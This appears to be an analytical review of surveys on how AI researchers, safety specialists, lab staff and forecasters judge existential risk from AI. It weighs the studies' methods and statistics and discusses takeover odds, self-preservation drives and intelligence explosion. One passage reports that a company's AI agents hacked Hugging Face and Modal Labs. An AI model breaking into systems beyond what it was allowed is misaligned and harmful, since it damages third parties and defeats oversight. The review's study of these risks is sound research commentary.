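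Some of the more common worries differed by sector. Company researchers named hype more often than others did (7% against 4%) and jobs more often than university researchers did (9% against 7%). Almost no company researchers named environmental harm, compared with 2% of university researchers. With 51 categories and five traits, the team could have run more than 250 tests, of which about 13 would look significant by chance. The differences for hype and the environment are large enough to remain significant after a correction for that many tests, but the difference for jobs may not be.

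Responses on existential risk differed most clearly between researchers who thought AGI was inevitable and those who did not. About 5% of the first group named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of the second. Based on each group's share of respondents (51% and 24%), that is roughly 95 people against nine, a gap too wide to be due to chance. The NLP survey and the 2012–13 poll also linked concern about catastrophe to taking general AI seriously. However, believing that AGI is inevitable is an opinion, not a measure of expertise, and the UCL team left respondents to define "AGI" themselves.

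O'Donovan and colleagues also conclude that the researchers closest to AI are more uncertain about it, and that the survey therefore supports the idea that "distance lends enchantment". Their published comparisons do not test this among researchers, because none compares those whose jobs mostly involve AI with those whose jobs involve it less. One comparison with the public suggests the opposite. Asked what material companies should be allowed to train AI on, 5% of the researchers answered "don't know", against 25% of the British public in a separate survey.

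### Benefits and risks

On a question with fixed answers, 54% of respondents said AI had more benefits than risks, 33% said the two were about equal and 9% said the risks were greater, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). In a 2023 survey of the British public, 28% thought the risks were greater.

Whether respondents saw more benefits than risks does not indicate how likely they thought a catastrophe was. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, and almost half of them still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. In the UCL survey, researchers who believed AGI was inevitable were more likely than others to name existential risk or alignment, but also to see more benefits than risks and to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

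The paper reports that company researchers were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. The sectors did not differ significantly on whether most people fail to understand those risks, or on whether computer scientists are best placed to understand them. The paper does not break down researchers' views on the balance of benefits and risks by research area, career stage or sector.

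### Two readings of the 3%

In the title of her article, Karanam asks whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat of AI, and answers "Our survey suggests not". She concludes that most respondents "were not preoccupied with apocalyptic scenarios". O'Donovan and colleagues call the result a corrective to the focus on long-term, speculative risks in AI safety. They argue that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology", whose dangers come mainly from how people use it.

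A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5%, the median in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, and still name misinformation as their main worry, because misinformation is already happening and they think extinction is unlikely. The UCL question allowed only one main worry, so it did not measure how many respondents would have ranked extinction second or third.

The UCL survey's own figures show how much that restriction matters. When respondents could select any number of harms from a list, 77% chose misinformation, according to Tech Brew, but only 8.8% named it in the written question, about a ninth as many. The drop was proportionally larger for the use of personal data without consent, which 65% selected from the list, while only 4% wrote about privacy. If existential risk followed the same pattern as misinformation, 3.4% of written answers would correspond to about 30% of respondents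 choosing it from a list. There is no particular reason to expect that pattern, but a low share of written answers clearly does not mean that few people share a worry.

The AI Impacts surveys also show that the same researchers often worry about misinformation and give high estimates of extinction risk. If the 2023 shares for serious concern about misinformation (86%) and for catastrophe estimates of at least 10% (47%) both apply to the whole sample, at least 33% of respondents held both views. Most also worried about other present-day harms, with 73% concerned about authoritarian misuse and 71% about economic inequality, according to PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*.

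So Karanam's title claims too much, though her statement that most researchers are not preoccupied with extinction is well supported. But the reply is less convincing for people with high estimates. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 25% or more. It seems hard to rank a one-in-four chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment below fake news. If the UCL sample contained the same proportion of such people, at most about one in seven of them named existential risk as their main worry. Even if every answer in the five related categories came from this group, more than half of them would have written about something else.

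UCL surveyed a wider population, which could explain part of this, because people who only apply AI tools may give lower estimates than conference authors. But even if only one in eight UCL respondents would have put the risk at 25% or more, nearly three quarters of those people must have named a different worry. Timing explains little, since both surveys took place in or just before the second half of 2024. Some respondents may have taken "worries" to mean worries about AI as it exists now, or left out a danger they felt unable to influence.

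The probability questions may also create some of the concern they measure. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggests that the 2023 AI Impacts survey may have been biased toward an alarmist perspective. AI Impacts points out that half of its respondents rated everyday harms before the questionnaire mentioned extinction. Even so, respondents had to think about extinction to give it a probability. The UCL question avoids this problem, although it misses worries that do not come to mind immediately.

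A commenter on *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and argues that the probabilities researchers give when a survey asks for them are not their considered estimates. This would explain why so few people mention the danger unprompted when many assign it a substantial probability. But the numbers are unlikely to be entirely made up, because people who answered the five-outcome question in both 2016 and 2019 were moderately consistent in their overall scores, though not necessarily in their estimates of extinction risk.

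## AI safety specialists compared with other AI researchers

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) compares a handful of AI safety specialists, whose main work is reducing risks from advanced AI, with other AI experts. It also tests how well respondents know the main ideas of AI safety, and argues that much scepticism about catastrophe comes from not knowing them. The surveys of conference authors, NLP researchers and arXiv authors do not report separate results for safety specialists.

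### Field's survey

Field emailed 1,090 people who had published a paper or worked in machine learning for at least a year, and 111 took part. Most invitees were NeurIPS authors, and about 100 were PhD students. The safety researchers came mainly from the ERA:AI Fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey, so they may not be typical of AI safety researchers elsewhere.

The paper describes 66.3% of respondents as academics, 16.3% as company staff, 9.3% as safety researchers and 8.1% as other. These percentages match 57, 14, 8 and 7 people out of 86, but no whole numbers out of 111 produce them. The safety researchers' average ratings are all multiples of one seventh, so they probably come from only seven people.

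Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field based the statements on objections that AI researchers had raised in interviews with Vael Gates, and defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The ratings measure attitudes to risk, not catastrophe estimates. The averages for six of the statements were:

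| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Company staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
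| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The sample included only seven safety researchers, but chance is unlikely to explain the largest gaps. Ratings of the first statement had a standard deviation of 1.19, so the 1.7-point gap between safety researchers and academics has a standard error of about 0.5. That gap and the one on turning AIs off would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for nine statements, but the others would not. Academics and company staff differed by only 0.3 points on the first statement, less than one standard error.

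### Two clusters of opinion

Respondents who thought the risks were overstated also tended to think that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and that people can always turn them off. Field calls this the "AI as controllable tool" perspective. The opposing perspective, "AI as uncontrollable agent", is that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. Respondents' preferences about when to build AGI were related to these perspectives. Those who wanted AGI soon rated the statement about turning AIs off 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted AGI.

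Field identified the clusters by grouping statements whose ratings had a correlation of at least 0.25, not by grouping respondents. The same correlations would appear if respondents were spread evenly between the two extremes, so they do not show that AI experts form two camps. Many respondents also mixed the two views. Since 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, at least 20% agreed with both.

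### Familiarity with safety concepts

Field asked how well respondents knew four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning. The safety terms included *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal. Another was *scalable oversight*, methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than humans.

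A third of respondents had never heard of the AI alignment problem (how to make AI systems reliably pursue human values) or knew it only by name. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight and 63% for instrumental convergence. But over 40% were equally unfamiliar with two of the machine learning terms, empirical risk minimization and Markov random fields, so both fields had terms that many respondents didn't know. 37% of respondents knew at least a little about instrumental convergence, including 21% who knew it well or fairly well, but the paper's abstract wrongly says that only 21% had heard of it.

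Field's evidence that the least familiar respondents were the least concerned consists mainly of three results:

- Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated.
- Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest.
- Among those more familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% agreed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it.

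These associations are modest. A correlation of −0.23 means that familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variance in answers. The second difference just reaches statistical significance, but the 15% is only three or four people. The third difference is not statistically significant.

The safety researchers may also have produced most of the correlation themselves. They made up about 8% of the sample and rated the claim that risks are overstated 1.4 standard deviations lower than everyone else. If they also knew instrumental convergence two standard deviations better, these differences alone would produce a correlation of

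0.08 × 0.92 × 1.4 × (−2) ≈ −0.21

even if familiarity made no difference among the other respondents. Field gives the correlation only for the whole sample. Without a separate figure for academics and company staff, it is unclear whether the result says anything about ordinary AI researchers beyond the fact that safety researchers know their own field's terms and worry about its subject.

### Probability estimates from people who work on AI risk

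Three other surveys asked people who work on AI risk for probabilities. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett contacted 135 researchers at AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent two questions to about 117 people at organisations including OpenAI, DeepMind and the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and 44 replied. In February 2026, attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, gave estimates before the event, and 59 agreed to have theirs published.

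| Survey | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues, 2020 | Existential catastrophe due to AI | 10% | 23% |
| Bensinger, 2021 | Much worse future because of too little technical safety research | 20% | 30% |
| Bensinger, 2021 | Much worse future because AI systems do not do what the people deploying them intended | 30% | 40% |
| Summit, 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% |

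The AI Impacts surveys found medians of 5% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, but they asked about a narrower outcome than the surveys of 2020 and 2021. Clarke and colleagues counted it as an existential catastrophe if humanity survived but fell permanently and drastically short of its potential. Bensinger asked whether the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been", which could include a future that is good but far from the best possible. The summit question did not mention AI, so the answers include the risk of nuclear war and other disasters.

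Because the 2020 and 2021 results differ, quoting a single figure for "AI safety researchers" could mislead. Clarke and colleagues offered fourteen answer options below 10% but only two above 90%, which may have encouraged low answers. Bensinger let respondents write any number. MIRI staff were also more common in his sample, with five of the 27 respondents who named an employer, compared with one of 43 in the earlier survey. Those five gave an average of 80% on the question about AI systems not doing what people intended, compared with 28% among respondents who named another employer.

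The summit attendees' estimates overlapped with those of ordinary AI researchers, even though the organisers acknowledge that the group was probably skewed towards people already convinced that these risks deserve dedicated attention. A quarter of attendees gave 14% or less, while a quarter of the researchers in the 2024 AI Impacts survey gave 25% or more. A typical attendee gave about the same estimate as a researcher at that survey's 75th percentile.

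Bensinger's published answers allow a comparison between technical researchers and those who work on strategy or governance. This table leaves out eight people who ticked both boxes or neither:

| Group | People | Too little safety research: median (mean) | AI not doing what people intended: median (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety only | 26 | 22.5% (34%) | 35% (42%) |
| Strategy or governance only | 10 | 12% (19%) | 16.5% (32%) |

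Technical researchers gave higher estimates, but the samples are too small to say they were generally more worried. The gap between the means on the second question is about 10 points, with a standard error of about 11. Without the four people from MIRI, the technical group's medians fall to 20% and 30%. Clarke and colleagues did not publish a comparison of this kind.

### Learning or selection

AI safety specialists give fairly high estimates of AI risk, but a survey that questions each person only once cannot show how much of this comes from what they learned in the field and how much from the worries that led them to choose it.

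Suppose that students who go on to work in AI safety estimate the risk of extinction from AI at 20% on average before they start, while their classmates estimate it at 8%. Five years later, the first group's average is 26% and the second's is still 8%. A survey at that point would find an 18-point gap, but two thirds of it would have existed before anyone entered the field. This self-selection is a greater problem when comparing AI safety specialists with other researchers than when comparing researchers by career stage or research impact, because fear of extinction is rarely the reason people become professors or are widely cited.

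People who become less worried may also leave for other jobs, which would raise the average estimate among those who remain even if nobody became more worried. A study that follows entrants would therefore need to record their estimates before they join and keep surveying those who leave. It would also need a comparison group of similar researchers in other areas, since everyone's estimates may change when new AI systems appear. None of these surveys did this.

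The nearest evidence comes from Clarke and colleagues, who asked respondents how their views had changed since their first year in the field, focusing on a scenario in which a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. They found that 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate of its probability. This suggests that more time in the field does not necessarily make people more worried. However, respondents were relying on memory and may have moved some of that probability to other kinds of catastrophe. The survey also did not include people who had left the field.

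### Before and after exposure

A quicker test is to show the arguments to people who have not chosen to study them and see whether their views change. Field did this by randomly assigning each respondent one of four readings. Three were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a *WIRED* article about AI that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading.

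Concern rose slightly, but Field found no significant effect. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, so about 22 read each text. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, two groups of that size would need to differ by about half a point for the difference to be significant, which is a lot to expect from a few minutes' reading. The experiment makes a large, immediate effect unlikely but provides little evidence about what years of study might do.

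In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 machine learning researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. The interviews mainly covered the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that they will have an incentive to avoid being switched off. Gates contacted 86 of the researchers again five or six months later, and 82 replied. About half of the researchers reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% had done something new at work as a result.

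This is good evidence that many AI researchers had not already settled their views on the subject, but weaker evidence that learning about it raises their estimates of the risk of catastrophe. In the follow-up, the interviewer asked only whether the interview had a lasting effect, not in which direction, and there was no comparison group. Being asked by the interviewer may also have made participants more likely to say "yes" out of politeness.

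In the interviews, roughly 62% of researchers who had heard of AI alignment called the first argument valid at some point, compared with roughly 53% of those who had not. In samples this small, chance could easily explain the difference. Research area seemed to matter more. Over 80% of people in safety-related areas, a broad category that included privacy, fairness and interpretability, accepted the argument, compared with fewer than half of those in computer vision or NLP. However, the groups overlapped, some were very small, and selection could also explain the pattern.

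The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* answered the same probability question before and after a talk. The speaker was Nate Soares, president of MIRI, who co-wrote the paper about the survey. Afterwards, 89 people could be matched across both surveys:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
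| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One other person had never heard the arguments before. Newcomers changed their answers the most, as one would expect if hearing the arguments raises concern but has less effect on people who already know them. Only two of the self-described experts changed their answers, so the apparent fall in that group means very little. Most of the audience were not AI researchers, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

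Before the talk, people who knew more about the arguments did not give significantly higher estimates. However, newcomers who were not worried had little reason to attend, so the newcomers who did were probably more worried than newcomers in general. This could hide an association between familiarity and concern in the wider population.

Even a well-designed experiment would show only whether exposure changes people's estimates, not whether the new estimates are more accurate. A skilful speaker can raise an audience's estimates with a bad argument. To separate learning from persuasion, researchers could present the best case on each side and test whether people can explain both before asking for their estimates again.

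### Does knowing the vocabulary count as expertise?

Sceptics can accept that safety specialists know more about AI safety and still deny that this makes their estimates more reliable, just as knowing more about astrology does not make someone better at predicting the future. On this view, Field's familiarity test measures how much someone has read of a literature whose basic assumptions are in dispute. A person could know every term on Field's list without having questioned the tacit assumptions behind claims of existential risk from AI, which *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviews.

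Objections of this kind also affect who answers surveys. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions in the 2023 AI Impacts survey and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He did not decline because he was unfamiliar with AI or the survey's subject.

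One reply is that critics should at least know the arguments they reject. Someone who says that people can always turn off a dangerous AI has not answered the argument that a capable system would have a reason to prevent this. Field quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares AI researchers without a background in safety to software developers who are not cybersecurity experts. The comparison is fair but limited, because cybersecurity experts can test their claims against real attacks, while nobody can yet check an estimate of the risk of human extinction.

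Scepticism about existential risk from AI is prominent in the media, but *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026) finds that it has received little rigorous academic treatment. The paper reconstructs three common arguments for scepticism, including that the subject is a distraction and that there will be checkpoints at which people can intervene. If sceptics have rarely set out their case in detail, safety specialists have had fewer strong objections to learn from, and their knowledge of the literature may be one-sided.

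In Field's survey, some respondents who were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence" evidently accepted a similar idea. Although 63% had at most heard of the term, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. Gates's interviews help test this because Gates explained the arguments before asking researchers what they thought of them. Of the 95 who responded to the first argument, 40 never called it valid. Some said that developers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work or catch it in testing, and others said that AI systems do not need to be perfectly aligned.

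Interviewees who rejected the arguments had a lower average h-index than the others. Those who accepted both arguments tended to work at higher-ranked universities (a correlation of about 0.37 among 67 people), though this was one of many comparisons in a small sample. Safety researchers in Field's survey, however, were slightly less familiar with machine learning concepts than other respondents.

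## University researchers, company researchers and laboratory staff

People who build the most capable AI models see new results before anyone else. Their estimates of the risk could therefore be better informed than those of university researchers, but their employers' interests could also bias those estimates. Surveys of conference authors can hardly test either possibility, because most record only whether a respondent works at a university or a company.

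In these surveys, "industry" means anyone who works at a company, whether OpenAI or a bank, and has published at a conference. It excludes laboratory staff who do not publish, and the surveys will miss more of them if laboratories keep more of their research secret.

A few laboratory researchers also have little effect on the average for all company researchers. If they make up a tenth of the company group and their catastrophe estimates average 20 points higher than those of other company researchers, they raise the group's mean by only 2 points. With 300 company researchers, 1,000 university researchers and a standard deviation of 23 points, the gap between the sectors would have to be about 3 points to be statistically significant. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, both sectors had a median of 5%, and company researchers were less likely to respond. The equal medians are therefore very weak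 evidence about views at the leading laboratories.

### Pew's survey of experts in the United States

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, compared the two sectors in a survey of AI experts living in the United States. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) listed the authors and presenters at 21 conferences held in 2023 and 2024. These included NeurIPS and AAAI, conferences on ethics and policy, and trade events such as the AI in Finance Summit New York.

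Of the 8,377 people on the list, 1,013 completed the survey between August and October 2024, a response rate of 12%. The first 600 invitations produced very few replies, so the team rewrote the invitation and later offered a $25 gift card.

Universities and colleges employed 66% of the respondents (about 670 people) and private companies employed 21% (about 210). Most of the others worked for nonprofits or governments, or had no paid job. The two main groups answered as follows:

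| Opinion | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 45% | 54% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 12% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 55% | 63% |
| AI will have a negative effect on the US over 20 years | 17% | 10% |
| AI is more likely to benefit me than harm me | 75% | 80% |
| AI is more likely to harm me than benefit me | 16% | 11% |
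| I want more control over how AI is used in my life | 61% | 50% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 56% | 48% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 39% |

In groups of this size, a gap must be about eight points to be statistically significant if opinion is evenly split, or about five if only 10–15% of people hold the opinion. The 21-point gap in confidence in companies is well above both thresholds. Company experts were also clearly less likely to expect a negative effect on the country. The gap in confidence in the government is borderline, and McClain and colleagues describe the two sectors as similar on that question.

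The results on personal concern are less clear. A larger share of company experts was mainly excited, but the share who were mainly concerned was almost the same in both groups. Much of the difference in excitement comes from the share who felt both equally, which was 39% in the university group and 34% in the company group.

Gender made more difference than sector. Among all experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected a positive effect on the country. For gender alone to explain the eight-point gap between the sectors, the share of women would have to differ between them by about 30 points, which is unlikely because women made up only 21% of the sample. Age made little difference, with 57% of experts under 30 and 54% of those aged 45 or over expecting a positive effect. The large share of students in the sample (40%) therefore probably does not explain the gap either.

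Experts aged 45 or over were about half as likely as younger ones to be mainly concerned about AI in daily life (8%, compared with 16–17%). But they were more likely to be equally concerned and excited, so it is not clear that concern falls with seniority.

The survey measured attitudes and did not ask for the probability of extinction. Its closest question was how likely AI was to "cause major harm to humans" within 20 years. Among all experts, 20% thought this extremely or very likely, 30% somewhat likely, and 46% not too likely or not at all likely. Major harm could mean far less than extinction, and the report does not break these answers down by sector. It also gives only overall figures for worries about regulation, with 56% fearing that the government would not go far enough and 28% that it would go too far.

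### Interviews with researchers at leading laboratories

Severin Field, whose 2025 survey compared AI safety specialists with other researchers, also led an interview study that separates laboratory staff from the rest of industry. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. It counts only xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as "frontier" companies, meaning those with the most capable language models.

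Seven of the participants worked at one of these companies and four used to work at one. Nine were academics, including five PhD students. Three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

The team invited 182 people. It found seven of the participants through their papers, eight through conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. Some of those contacts came from the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, which trains AI safety researchers and funded the study, so the sample may lean towards people who take the risks of AI seriously.

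Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and followed a list of 14 main questions. The interviewer asked how AI would speed up AI research and whether this would lead to an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems build better and better successors, at an increasing pace, until they no longer need human help. The interviewer also asked whether companies would release such systems, whether colleagues discussed the subject, how worried participants were about it compared with other AI risks, and what governments should do. The interviewer did not ask participants to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

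Twenty of the 25 participants named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. In 18 interviews, participants said it would make other dangers worse, and in 17 they feared that people would not be able to adapt quickly enough. Only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself. Others, mostly academics, thought it possible but were not very worried.

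In a study by Field and colleagues, all the participants at frontier companies described regular discussions of such scenarios at work, which their leaders encouraged, while academics had often given the subject little thought. One PhD student said that raising it at a university could get a researcher "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Laboratory researchers mostly expected steady improvements to lead to automated research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas.

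Both groups had exceptions. One professor saw no obstacle to AI doing the work of a PhD student, and one laboratory researcher expected gradual change instead of a sudden leap.

Participants suggested several reasons for the divide. A former laboratory researcher said that people inside the companies had repeatedly seen arguments against rapid progress fail. If so, their views reflect useful experience. But participants also said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for laboratories, and that the need to attract investors gives companies a reason to exaggerate. Neither would make laboratory opinion more accurate. Academics face their own pressures, including a culture that rewards criticism and the memory of decades of unfulfilled promises about AI.

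Some of the apparent difference between laboratories and universities may be a difference between Silicon Valley and other places. Participants said that scepticism about an intelligence explosion was widespread in China, including at companies, and described similar attitudes in Germany and the United Kingdom.

The groups are too small to measure the divide. With seven laboratory researchers and nine academics, a difference on a yes-or-no question would be significant only if it were extreme, for example if all seven laboratory researchers agreed and at most four academics did. Working alone, Field developed the categories for analysing the interviews, and the team did not test whether a second person would have developed the same ones. The team used Anthropic's model Claude to classify participants' positions on the main questions. Participants generally thought that their colleagues shared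 their views, but the NLP survey showed that researchers can badly misjudge opinion in their own field.

The interviews may be compatible with the Pew survey, in which company experts were more positive than academics, because people who expect AI to become very powerful may expect both greater benefits and greater dangers, as the AGI conference group did in 2012–13. The two studies also covered different people, since Pew's company group could include anyone from a laboratory researcher to a speaker at a finance conference.

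Laboratory staff may come to know much more than outsiders about what AI can do. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, ten expected companies to keep models that can speed up AI research in-house, and only four expected a public release. If the ten are right, university researchers will have to judge the risk without access to the most relevant systems.

### The July 2026 letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), it had 1,134 signatures on the first day, all from people at companies building frontier models. These included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, as well as smaller firms such as Thinking Machines. By 2 August it had 1,324, and Willison (2026) lists Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and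 Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence among the signatories. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) recounts that, a week before the letter, OpenAI revealed that its agents were behind the Hugging Face hack and had also broken into Modal Labs. The people who signed just after this alarming news might have been less willing to do so a month earlier.

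News reports differ on what the letter asked for. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presents it as a call for the US government to slow AI development. But the passage CNN quotes is about building tools, through US-backed international cooperation, to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it more accurately as a request for help building the means to slow down if this becomes necessary.

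Someone could sign such a letter with almost any estimate of catastrophe risk above zero. A person who puts the risk of extinction at 1% could easily want governments to be able to slow or halt AI development, just as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. A signatory might also be thinking of cyberattacks or unemployment. And someone who puts the risk at 30% might refuse to sign because they want an immediate halt, or because they do not trust the US government to manage one.

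Signing did not necessarily mean criticising an employer, either. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes an OpenAI statement that the world may at some point need to pace AI advancement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said much the same on a podcast after the hacking incident, Axios reports. The letter is therefore good evidence that concern about the speed of AI development extends beyond safety teams to the top of the leading companies. But support from executives may also have encouraged some employees to sign.

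### Those who did not sign

The number of signatures does not show what share of laboratory staff is worried. If 10,000 employees could have signed, the 1,324 signatories would be about 13% of them. Even if every signatory feared a catastrophe, the share of all staff with that fear would be 13% if everyone who had it signed, but 53% if only a quarter of them did. The letter was also open to employees in general, so the signatures do not measure the views of researchers alone.

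People may stay silent because they disagree, are busy, have not seen the letter, dislike its wording or fear for their careers. The South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports that in 2024 current and former employees of the two companies complained that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns outside their companies, and asked for protection from retaliation. Such agreements would silence worried employees more than unworried ones. But employees who consider the danger exaggerated have little reason to organise a letter about it, and may not want to contradict their chief executive in public.

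Individual statements with probabilities are clearer than signatures but no more representative. Paul Christiano, for example, puts the odds of an AI takeover at roughly even if there is an unrestrained race. A former colleague who put them at 1% would have less reason to announce it, and journalists would have less reason to report it. Collecting more statements would not correct this bias, because people with low estimates would still be missing.

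A random sample of laboratory staff would remove much of the selection bias, because it would include people who never sign letters or post their opinions. None of the surveys or interview studies described so far used one. Bensinger's 2021 survey reached people at OpenAI and DeepMind, but it targeted those who worked on AI risk. Field and colleagues chose participants partly to get a variety of views.

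Such a survey would not need to be very large. If answers varied as much as they did in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, a random sample of 400 employees would be enough to measure their average catastrophe estimate to within about 2.3 percentage points. Researchers would need a staff list, which only the companies could provide, and most of the people selected would have to answer. Employees would also have to trust that their managers could not trace their answers.

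## AI specialists compared with other experts in forecasting panels

Almost everyone in the surveys and interviews above works on AI, so the results can't show whether AI specialists are more worried than experts in other fields. The Forecasting Research Institute has run two projects that include people from other fields. In 2022 it held a tournament on threats to humanity, and since June 2025 it has asked a panel for regular forecasts about AI. Both projects also include superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments but don't need to know much about AI.

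### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and ended shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters. The others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general.

According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then debated in online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Each superforecaster team then merged with an expert team, and the members debated again and submitted new individual forecasts.

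It is hard to reward accurate forecasts about the year 2100, especially forecasts of human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay if it happened. For long-run questions, the institute therefore used *reciprocal scoring*, in which participants also predict other participants' answers and earn more the closer they come. If the experts' median was 3%, a participant who predicted 3% would score better than one who predicted 10%, whatever either believed about the risk. Astral Codex Ten's blog review *The Extinction Tournament* adds that participants could also win money for persuasive arguments and for correct forecasts of smaller events, such as a limited nuclear exchange.

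The tournament counted a fall in the world's population to below 5,000 as extinction. It did not count permanent disempowerment, so its question is narrower than the one in the AI Impacts surveys and should draw lower answers. Grace and colleagues list these medians for extinction caused by AI by 2100:

| Group | People | Median | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 88 | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
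| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 59, including the AI experts | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| AI experts | part of the 59 above | 3% | 0.49–10.00% |
| General existential risk experts | 15 | 4.75% | 1.9–14.0% |

At least 23 of the 59 seem to have been AI experts, because that many answered a follow-up survey.

Knowledge of AI does not appear to be the main cause of concern. If it were, the nuclear and biological experts should have resembled the superforecasters, but their median was about five times as high, and the two intervals do not overlap. The nuclear and biological experts' interval lies entirely inside the AI experts' much wider one, so the difference between 2% and 3% could easily be due to chance. People who study existential risk in general, not the AI experts, gave the highest median, but that group was tiny and its interval overlaps with those of both other expert groups.

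The 95% intervals for AI experts and superforecasters overlap only between 0.49% and 0.75%, and such intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is statistically significant. On a logarithmic scale, which suits estimates that differ by multiples, the difference is a little over twice its standard error, so it is narrowly significant by the usual threshold. The tournament is therefore better evidence that superforecasters differ from people who work on catastrophic risks than that knowing about AI has any special effect.

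Selection could explain much of that difference, as it could for AI safety specialists. The organisers recruited partly through an open call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, in which they asked applicants about their views on existential risk. Among the experts, 42% had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which gives such risks high priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

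The tournament's "AI experts" were not necessarily machine learning researchers. In an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, said he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He thought that a respectable publication related to one of the risks was enough to qualify as an expert. He dealt with only a small fraction of the 169 participants, so he could have missed the machine learning researchers. But the AI experts may have had more in common with the AI safety and governance staff in earlier surveys than with NeurIPS authors.

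### Why the groups did not converge

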